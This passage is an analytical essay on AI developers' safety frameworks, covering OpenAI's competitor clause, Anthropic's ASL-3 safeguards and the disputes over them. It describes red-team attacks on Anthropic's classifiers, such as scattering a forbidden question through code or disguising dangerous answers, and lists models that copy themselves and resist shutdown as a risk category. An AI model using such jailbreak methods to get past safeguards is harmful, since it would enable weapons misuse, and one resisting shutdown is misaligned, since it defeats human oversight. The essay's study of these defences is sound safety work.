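Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to hold the model back until its safeguards reduced the risk to medium. The clause allows it to cite the rival's release as a reason to stop waiting. This most benefits a developer whose safeguards are late, and gives it less reason to hurry to finish them once a careless rival appears. OpenAI did not say when it would restore a safeguard it had lowered, or whether it would do so if the rival improved its own.

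The same wording might affect OpenAI's promise to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The clause also covers rivals with Critical models and lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires, so someone at the company could argue that a lower standard would end the halt. OpenAI did not settle the point, saying only that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

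### How small reductions add up

In a hypothetical case, four developers offer models with High biological capability, and the models together pose 100 units of risk. One careless developer accounts for 70 units and the other three for 10 each. Each of the three thinks an increase of less than 10 percent in the total is too small to matter.

Suppose OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, and the risk from its model rises from 10 units to 18. This raises the total risk across all developers from 100 units to 108, an increase of 8 percent. Another developer does the same and raises the total to 116, a further 7.4 percent. The last one raises it to 124, a further 6.9 percent. Each developer has passed its own test and is still far more careful than the least careful one, but together they have increased the total risk by 24 percent.

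They can then lower their safeguards again, because each new assessment starts from the risk left by the last reduction. If all three kept going until they were only slightly better than the careless developer, the total would approach 280. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents it from falling to that developer's level. But if an even more careless developer entered the market, the minimum would fall for everyone.

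Williams and colleagues describe this gradual decline as a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also warn of a faster decline, in which one developer abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage. Both arguments are theoretical, and the brief gives no example of developers lowering their safeguards in this way. Still, the clause does not protect against the gradual version. OpenAI could have measured every reduction against the risk on a fixed date, as it does with the 2021 tools in its biology threshold, or limited the combined effect of all reductions.

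As with Anthropic's clause, the reasoning is even weaker for models that might escape human control, because each such model adds its own danger. OpenAI still applied the clause to all three areas in which the framework can require safeguards, including AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

### The case for the clause

A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some questions from vaccine researchers, and the people who maintain it could be working on other protections. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no restrictions, OpenAI may be accepting these drawbacks to prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues accept that relaxing safeguards seems reasonable in such a case, although they think developers will often misjudge whether they are in one.

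The clause is also stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. OpenAI could lower its safeguard requirements only after the rival had the model, and it still had to be more careful than that rival. But unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to press the US government for regulation.

This defense is strongest for published weights, because nobody can recall them or monitor their use. It is much weaker for a closed model, whose owner might fix its safeguards next week. The clause would have been fairly easy to defend if OpenAI had limited it to misuse of freely available models.

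Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules compare a new system with existing ones, but they require it to be at least as safe. The brief also raises a legal problem. If a worker falls ill after exposure at several asbestos mines, some courts hold each mine liable even though the others would have made him ill anyway. A developer that recognized a danger, introduced a safeguard and then weakened it because of a rival might face similar liability.

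### Other changes to the required safeguards

OpenAI made many other changes in April 2025. The table covers only those that affect when the company must have a safeguard and how good the safeguard must be.

| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | OpenAI's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical | The lower levels played no part in its work | Little by itself |
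| Standard for release | Safeguards bring the risk down to medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed method | Less definite |
| Model that lets anyone make a known biological threat | Critical; capability work stops until the risk is reduced | High; safeguards before release | Critical now means a new kind of threat | Loosened |
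| Persuasion | A graded risk | Outside the framework | Does not fit its criteria for severe harm | Removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Graded with chemical and biological weapons | A subject for research | Full study requires classified information | Loosened |
| Models that copy themselves and resist shutdown | Part of a graded category | A subject for research | Threat not yet well enough understood | Loosened |

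OpenAI loosened some requirements but added others. It specified security controls for High models and began writing Safeguards Reports, which describe how the protections work and what risk remains. It also required safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability. This requirement later led to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Some reactions exaggerated how much the release rule had changed. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in the *Fortune* report *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards were good enough. They also wrote that OpenAI might release a critical-risk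 model if a rival had already released one. The clause does cover such models, but it does not excuse OpenAI from having safeguards.

Some experts in the article praised the clearer categories and the attention to models that evade their safeguards, while others objected to the removal of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the removal was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

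OpenAI answered that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society. It said it would address them by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. These measures may work, but under the framework, persuasive ability alone could no longer delay a release.

OpenAI (2026) returned to part of this subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the risks it covers. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and still preferred monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The document has no competitor clause and did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described as the foundation of its approach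 to the most serious risks and later set out to revise.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a less noticed change, saying the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a narrower set of examples. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

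The text largely supports his claim. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, a fine-tuned version "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly. That exception covers the most worrying cases in principle, but without a test OpenAI might not know that a model had improved. OpenAI did not mention the change in its change log. When OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, it does reassess the model if its earlier reports no longer fit the new use.

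OpenAI said it was updating models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework followed reports that the company had sharply shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". These statements address the speed of testing, but not Adler's point about models that OpenAI may not test at all.

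The competitor clause drew broader criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told *Fortune* that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signaling that none of its safety promises were fixed. Neither comment, as *Fortune* reported it, addressed the conditions attached to the clause. OpenAI had anticipated the objection and wrote that it would stay more protective than its rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". That promise limits how far one company can lower its safeguards, but as the example with four developers shows, it does not prevent several companies from lowering theirs together.

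Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified each provision by whether it demanded, requested, encouraged or allowed an action by the chief executive, the advisory group or the board committee. They found that the framework requested evaluation of a few risks and demanded evaluation of none. In their reading, it allowed the chief executive to release even very dangerous models, especially if other developers did so.

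The paper is right that OpenAI's CEO can overrule the advisory group, but he had the same power in 2023. It stresses that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but the same is true of almost any voluntary policy, so its main finding is less informative than it sounds. It also criticizes OpenAI for encouraging the release of models with medium capability, though the 2023 framework allowed those releases too. The analysis is good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards depend on the people in charge, but weaker evidence that the 2025 framework was worse than the 2023 one.

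### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to rivals' models when assessing risk, though the wording varied widely.

Google DeepMind left itself the most discretion in February 2025, when it said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept narrower versions of the idea. In the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), rivals can affect decisions in several ways.

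When Google DeepMind decides whether a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks is safe enough to release, it may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are as capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security for the model's weights than it normally recommends, if that security is at least as strong as that of similar models. For a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, it recommends security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, but says the whole field must adopt this.

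These provisions give Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI. They are part of Google DeepMind's normal review, so it doesn't need to announce using them. It also only has to match a rival's security, not exceed it. However, it defines its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless. It also leaves rivals' safeguards out of the factors it lists for releasing models that speed up AI research, where one developer's carelessness does little to justify another's. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, finds the new version better overall but still reliant on internal judgment.

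Meta took the comparison furthest in its February 2025 framework. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta could conclude that its own was below the threshold. It would then have no required safeguard to lower and no reduction to acknowledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by measuring dangerous abilities against older tools or a world without generative AI.

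Meta has since replaced that text with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta described the new framework as significantly updated and more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The 2025 wording is therefore evidence of how Meta once treated rivals, not of its current rule.

xAI's position is less certain. Williams and colleagues did not include it among the six companies, but they wrote "at least six", so its absence does not prove that xAI ignored rivals' models. xAI's newer framework, published on June 30, 2026, refers to the European Union's code of practice (xAI, 2026). According to the GovAI brief, that code appears to let developers compare their security with that of openly available models, but is unclear about comparisons for other safeguards.

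### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

Williams and colleagues report no case of a developer invoking a competitor clause, but this is weak evidence that none has, because they studied what the policies allowed and not how developers had acted. Whether any developer has publicly invoked one remains an open question.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. The finding concerns changes to written policies, and a developer can adopt a clause without ever using it. The institute's president had criticized OpenAI's clause from the start.

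If OpenAI used its clause and followed the conditions, it would have to announce this publicly. However, Google DeepMind could consider a rival's poor safeguards in an ordinary release decision without having to disclose it, and so could OpenAI's advisory group in its own reviews.

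## Anthropic's first ASL-3 safeguards, March to May 2025

A month after OpenAI published its competitor clause, Anthropic had to meet its own ASL-3 requirements for the first time. It could not show that its new model, Claude Opus 4, was safely below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Under the pause promise, Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready or hold the model back. It announced that the safeguards were ready and released the model on May 22, 2025.

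Anthropic also amended its policy twice in the eight weeks before the launch. Version 2.1 (March 31) dropped the 2023 commitment to define each safety level by the time a model reached the one below. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, eight days before the launch, narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing model weights.

| Provision | Before | After | Effect |
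|---|---|---|---|
| Help for state weapons programs (v2.1) | No threshold | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state is a threshold, with ASL-4 safeguards expected | Tightened |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress (v2.1) | At least ASL-3 security | At least ASL-4 security | Tightened |
| AI that automates an entry-level researcher (v2.1) | At least ASL-3 security, with more expected | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | Firmer on the affirmative case, lower than expected on security |
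| Definition of the next level (v2.1) | ASL-4 defined by the time a model reaches ASL-3 | Thresholds reconsidered at every upgrade | Loosened |
| Insiders that ASL-3 security must stop (v2.2) | All except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Only those without access to systems that process the weights | Loosened |

Anthropic called the changes in v2.1 "minor updates" and v2.2 "a minor revision". The first description understates the importance of the new thresholds, which made the policy stricter for very capable models. The items in the last two rows led to public disputes.

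### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous top model, on some proxy tests for weapons work. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but its rules since October 2024 had required the stronger safeguards in cases of doubt. The company called the step precautionary and kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

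Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed below the threshold but showed some improvement on the biological tests. After its release, Anthropic had decided to launch its next top model under ASL-3 whatever the test results. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and it expected the first version to have faults that only use would reveal.

The evidence never became much clearer. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic took on the burden of ASL-3 for a danger it could neither prove nor rule out. That counts in its favor, since it could have tried harder to argue that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

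### The safeguards

The biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted said that making such a weapon takes a long time and many separate steps, any of which can fail. An attacker would need to return to the model many times. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks rather than trying to keep every dangerous fact from users. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, so anyone who has one is in effect using an unprotected model.

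Anthropic's main defense was a pair of classifiers, smaller AI models that read users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block harmful ones. It added several layers behind them:

- Slower and more accurate monitoring programs review conversations afterward. They cannot stop an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the classifiers missed.
- Outside researchers earn rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired firms watch forums and black markets for them.
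- When someone finds a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and Anthropic trains a classifier on those. It aimed to close such gaps within days or weeks.
- Organizations with legitimate needs, such as some scientific users, can apply for exemptions from certain blocks. Anthropic checks their legitimacy, security and record, and keeps monitoring them.

At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic said it was considering extending them to some of the others. The ASL-3 standard called for robustness against misuse of "the capability in question", so limiting the classifiers to biology relied on the company's judgment that biology presented most of the danger. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders could not check it because Anthropic kept the details of its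 threat models secret to avoid helping potential attackers.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect the model weights. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. Security and related work took up 5.2 percent of the staff, just within the 5 to 10 percent expected under the policy.

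The most unusual control, which Anthropic calls an egress bandwidth control, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This slows theft because the weights of a large model take up so much space. If they fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give defenders time to notice the traffic and cut it off. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an intruder who had already broken into much of the network.

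Anthropic said many of these controls were standard practice at other security-conscious organizations. They required money, staff and some inconvenience, but few required new research. The classifiers did, so they are the better test of whether a promise can force a company to do research.

### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes how the classifiers work. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then generates examples of both allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or insert them into known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks.

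The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Later in training, the researchers judge the second classifier mainly on its highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high estimate ends the answer. They can cover a new danger by rewriting the list and training again.

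In the first of two main tests, Sharma and colleagues put prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited 405 people to break them through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 183 took an active part. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated that estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which could make it too high.

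None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant got answers to only six questions across all attempts. One report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the team found that a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions to sound innocent or by getting very long answers that scored points through their length.

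However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

For the second test, the team trained smaller and better-calibrated classifiers on a list about chemical weapons and attacked them with automated jailbreaks, including thousands that used methods absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attempts from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. The share of real conversations that Claude refused rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though it rose more for questions about chemistry. Running the model took 23.7 percent more computing power.

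These are different systems, so their results should not be combined. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the version that was too strict to use, while the practical version had undergone only automated tests. In January 2025, then, Anthropic had good evidence that a system could be strongly protective or practical to use, but weaker evidence that one system could be both.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. Based on their best participant, they assumed a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step of a weapons project and partial information otherwise. If a project has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. The researchers offered the model only as an illustration because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. Their contest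 suggests that difficulty varies, since four reports answered the hardest question and more than thirty answered the easiest. An attacker who needed help with only one or two steps would have much better odds.

### The successor and robustness in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and ask Claude to reassemble it. An attacker could also have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavorings. Disguised answers could get past the output classifier because it checked them without the question, which was needed to interpret them.

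Such tricks also make the model less capable, which limits their value. On a set of difficult science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 percent to 32 percent. But another cut it only to 49 percent, and the researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This worked better but took 50 percent more computation to run. To reduce that, they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity. Claude already produces that activity when it writes its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the system then combines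 the scores of the probe and the classifier with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

The table compares the four systems. Here, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets a system to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Found per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
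|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row probably describes something close to what Anthropic activated in May 2025. Before the launch, the company ran a bounty with its ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cunningham and colleagues tested the first-generation classifiers on the same model. Four of the 13 jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, and finding one took an average of 27 hours, which a determined group could spend.

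Whether this met the ASL-3 standard depends on the rest of the system, because fixing jailbreaks quickly also counted toward the standard. At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks and said it had identified remedies. So its claim to have met the standard rested not only on the classifiers but also on monitoring and repair, which are much harder for outsiders to test.

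Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak but no universal one. At the first generation's rate, they would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in the same number of queries. The result is encouraging, but the counts are so small that the difference could be due to luck. Expert testers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

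By January 2026, Anthropic had made misuse in this one area much harder, though not impossible, using a small fraction of the original computing power. The researchers all worked for the company, but they thanked British and American government testers for attacking various versions of the system. They measured the final refusal rate in December 2025 by running the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

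### The insiders who left the standard

Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders from those ASL-3 security had to stop. ASL-3 security did have to stop an ordinary engineer who had access to the weights and decided to steal them.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access. ASL-3 security must protect against basic insiders but need not protect against sophisticated ones.

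The labels are misleading because they describe access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department counts as "basic", while a junior researcher who can request an hour's access counts as "sophisticated". The definitions also overlap, since an employee who could request access but has not done so fits both.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the launch. By his summary, Anthropic believed that theft of the weights adds little to the danger of amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of a model able to automate an entry-level researcher do not depend on theft. He disagreed with both points and raised several other objections.

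He first asked how many people the exemption covered. Anthropic had not said what counts as a system that processes the weights. He thought a large share of the technical staff might qualify if the phrase includes anything more than using the model through a tightly restricted interface. Criminals also commonly break in by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organized crime without being protected against its own employees. And staff would lose an easy way to judge the company's security, which was to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves.

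The argument about criminals is good but not decisive. The standard still covered outside gangs that worked through an employee's computer, and Anthropic listed that route among the attacks it had prepared for. Some of its controls stop an intruder better than a dishonest employee. Malware on a laptop may fail because the computer runs only approved software, or because the thief doesn't have the physical key. A dishonest employee has the key and a plausible reason to use it. Requiring a second person's approval hinders both. Still, if a company can't stop an authorized employee, it has less protection against an outsider who has fully taken over that employee's account.

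Anthropic's reason is fairly convincing for Opus 4 itself. A disloyal engineer is unlikely to supply the model to an amateur bioterrorist, who could more easily look for a jailbreak. Greenblatt answered that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and that it could then spread. That could happen, but it would take several more steps, and he himself thought that weaker security for Opus 4 did not matter much for the time being.

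His objection is much stronger for AI research. Under v2.2, ASL-3 security had to be enough for every model between the ASL-3 and ASL-4 thresholds. That included models that could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, very quickly and at low cost, until they were about to dramatically accelerate the whole field. A rival company or government would have an obvious reason to recruit someone with access to such a model. Opus 4 had not reached that level, so the gap did no immediate harm. But Anthropic could have limited the insider exemption to models that had crossed the weapons threshold, and its reasoning would have supported that narrower change.

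Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had broken its policy before amending it. If the company concluded before May 14 that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, the old standard applied, and he saw little reason to change the standard if Anthropic already met it. He also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have reached its conclusion only after the amendment, though that would have left about a week before the launch.

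Nobody outside Anthropic has shown which account is true. Karnofsky later gave some evidence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that people at the company disagreed about the goal. Some wanted to prevent even skilled technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he believed Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its bandwidth limits.

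This makes the amendment look less like a sudden retreat, since some staff had already been working toward the lower standard. But the old text fits the higher standard better, and by Karnofsky's account Anthropic could not have met that standard in time. The policy had rules for late safeguards, but Anthropic instead changed what the safeguard had to do. It published the change with a marked-up copy of the text, so critics could find it within days. At the launch, it listed better protection against sophisticated insiders as future work.

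### Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4

The other dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model while its policy still did not define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 version had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that the policy did not contain them.

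Each side was right about part of the definition:

- Since v2.1, the policy had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 safeguards, namely substantial help to a state's weapons program and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.
- Anthropic had some way of testing for them, because it assessed Opus 4 before the launch and concluded that it did not need ASL-4. But it had not written those tests into the policy.
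- The safeguards were largely missing. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic planned to explain them "in a future update". For AI research, it said that security would have to stop theft by states and that it expected to need an affirmative case.

An ASL is a set of safeguards, so a list of model abilities is at most a partial definition of one. Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 in the way most readers of the 2023 policy would have expected.

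But Anthropic had withdrawn the promise seven weeks earlier. It recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy and in the changelog at the end of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), but did not mention it in the summary on its web page. Obsolete corrected its article to note the withdrawal. Anthropic broke no commitment in the policy in force on May 22 by releasing Opus 4 without a full definition. The spokesperson also disputed that the company could rewrite the policy at will, pointing to the board's role in approving changes.

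A sensible argument for dropping the old rule is that "define the next level" had become a less exact instruction than it was in 2023. By 2025 the thresholds no longer matched the levels one to one. The AI R&D-4 threshold, for automating an entry-level researcher, required ASL-3 security despite its number, while AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4.

But the new rule allows much less time to build the safeguards. Under v2.2, Anthropic had to describe the safeguards for a threshold "as soon as feasible" and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. In 2023 it had expected ASL-4 security to take years of advance planning. A developer that can wait to describe a safeguard until just before it is due could easily find that it has no time left to build it. Under the old deadline, Anthropic would have had to decide earlier on safeguards for ASL-4, where the research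 was least certain and early warning would have been most useful.

### What the policy contributed

Karnofsky gives the most detailed account of how the policy affected the work. He began advising Anthropic on it about a year after its adoption, joined full-time in January 2025 and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very much like the RSP, and that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

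He gives at least as much weight to the work that followed the research. Engineers have to build a classifier into the product before it can protect anyone, then keep it running cheaply as both change. Someone has to handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions it blocks and decide who should be exempt. The companies that sell Claude on their own platforms must run the same classifiers. These jobs belonged to busy people in different departments who did not all agree about the danger. The Responsible Scaling Officer could ask them all to contribute because the policy was a public goal that leadership supported.

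Writing the public report on the safeguards also helped, because it made staff collect information from across the company and see where the defenses were weakest. When someone later proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

He thinks the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work faster and to concentrate on protecting the model weights, especially through bandwidth limits. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. If he is right that Anthropic met the lower standard without those limits, the policy led to a good deal of work that its final wording did not require.

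Karnofsky is well placed to judge, but he isn't neutral, because he was defending his own rewrite of the policy. His argument is stronger if public goals can move a company without a threat to stop training, and he attributes most of the policy's force to such goals. But he also admits failures that embarrass Anthropic and is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on a few subjects was worth all the effort it received, which suggests he wasn't only trying to praise the company.

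The dates partly support him. Anthropic outlined real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact and rapid repair in its ASL-3 plans of October 2024, seven months before it needed them. In a footnote to their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues described the research as part of the company's RSP commitments. This shows that the policy and the research were connected while the work was under way, but not what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

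Commercial need explains some of the work on classifiers, but probably not why it began. The first usable classifiers made Claude almost a quarter more expensive to run and annoyed some legitimate customers, and few paying customers would have asked for them. A company might still have built them to avoid a scandal or prepare for regulation. Once Anthropic had decided to use classifiers, it had strong commercial reasons to make them cheaper and less intrusive, with or without a policy. The large savings of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence of the policy's influence than the original research.

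Other developers built similar defenses. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages: a fast classifier that looks for biological topics, and a second that uses more compute to check what the first one flags. This suggests that classifiers were a fairly natural solution and that Anthropic might have adopted them anyway. But OpenAI had its own framework that also required safeguards before release, so we can't tell from its example what a developer would do without such a framework.

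Greenblatt's comparison in May 2025 is more favorable to Anthropic. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but had much worse safeguards. Both companies had published frameworks by then, so if he was right, having a framework was not enough to produce safeguards like Anthropic's. Anthropic had also accepted that its own model might have crossed the threshold, and that judgment triggered its requirements.

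## Disputed readings of thresholds and safeguards, mid-2025 to February 2026

Anthropic left version 2.2 of its RSP in force from May 2025 until February 24, 2026, and OpenAI kept its April 2025 framework throughout that period. Because their models improved greatly in those months, more depended on each company's own judgment of whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and what the corresponding safeguard required. A company can relax a requirement without changing the policy's text by deciding either question in its own favor. It can also apply a safeguard that it might have avoided.

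### Biology tests that stopped settling the question

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities are what the company calls rule-out tests. A model that fails one probably lacks the ability, but a pass shows only that the test can no longer rule it out. A model may answer virology questions better than specialists and still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and practicing, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy.

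By early 2025, quick tests ruled out very little risk. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

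Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly judged in 2025 that the companies' tests gave no strong evidence that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help, largely because such tests reveal so little. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating ASL-3 because it found the danger plausible.

Trials with human participants give more direct evidence of whether a model helps people acquire biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which people had up to two days to draft an acquisition plan, which biodefense experts then graded. Participants who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

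*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gain on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a set of long virology tasks, on which novices scored about the same with or without the models.

None of this shows what happens in a laboratory. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggested tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed.

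### The wet-lab trial

A much larger experiment followed in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

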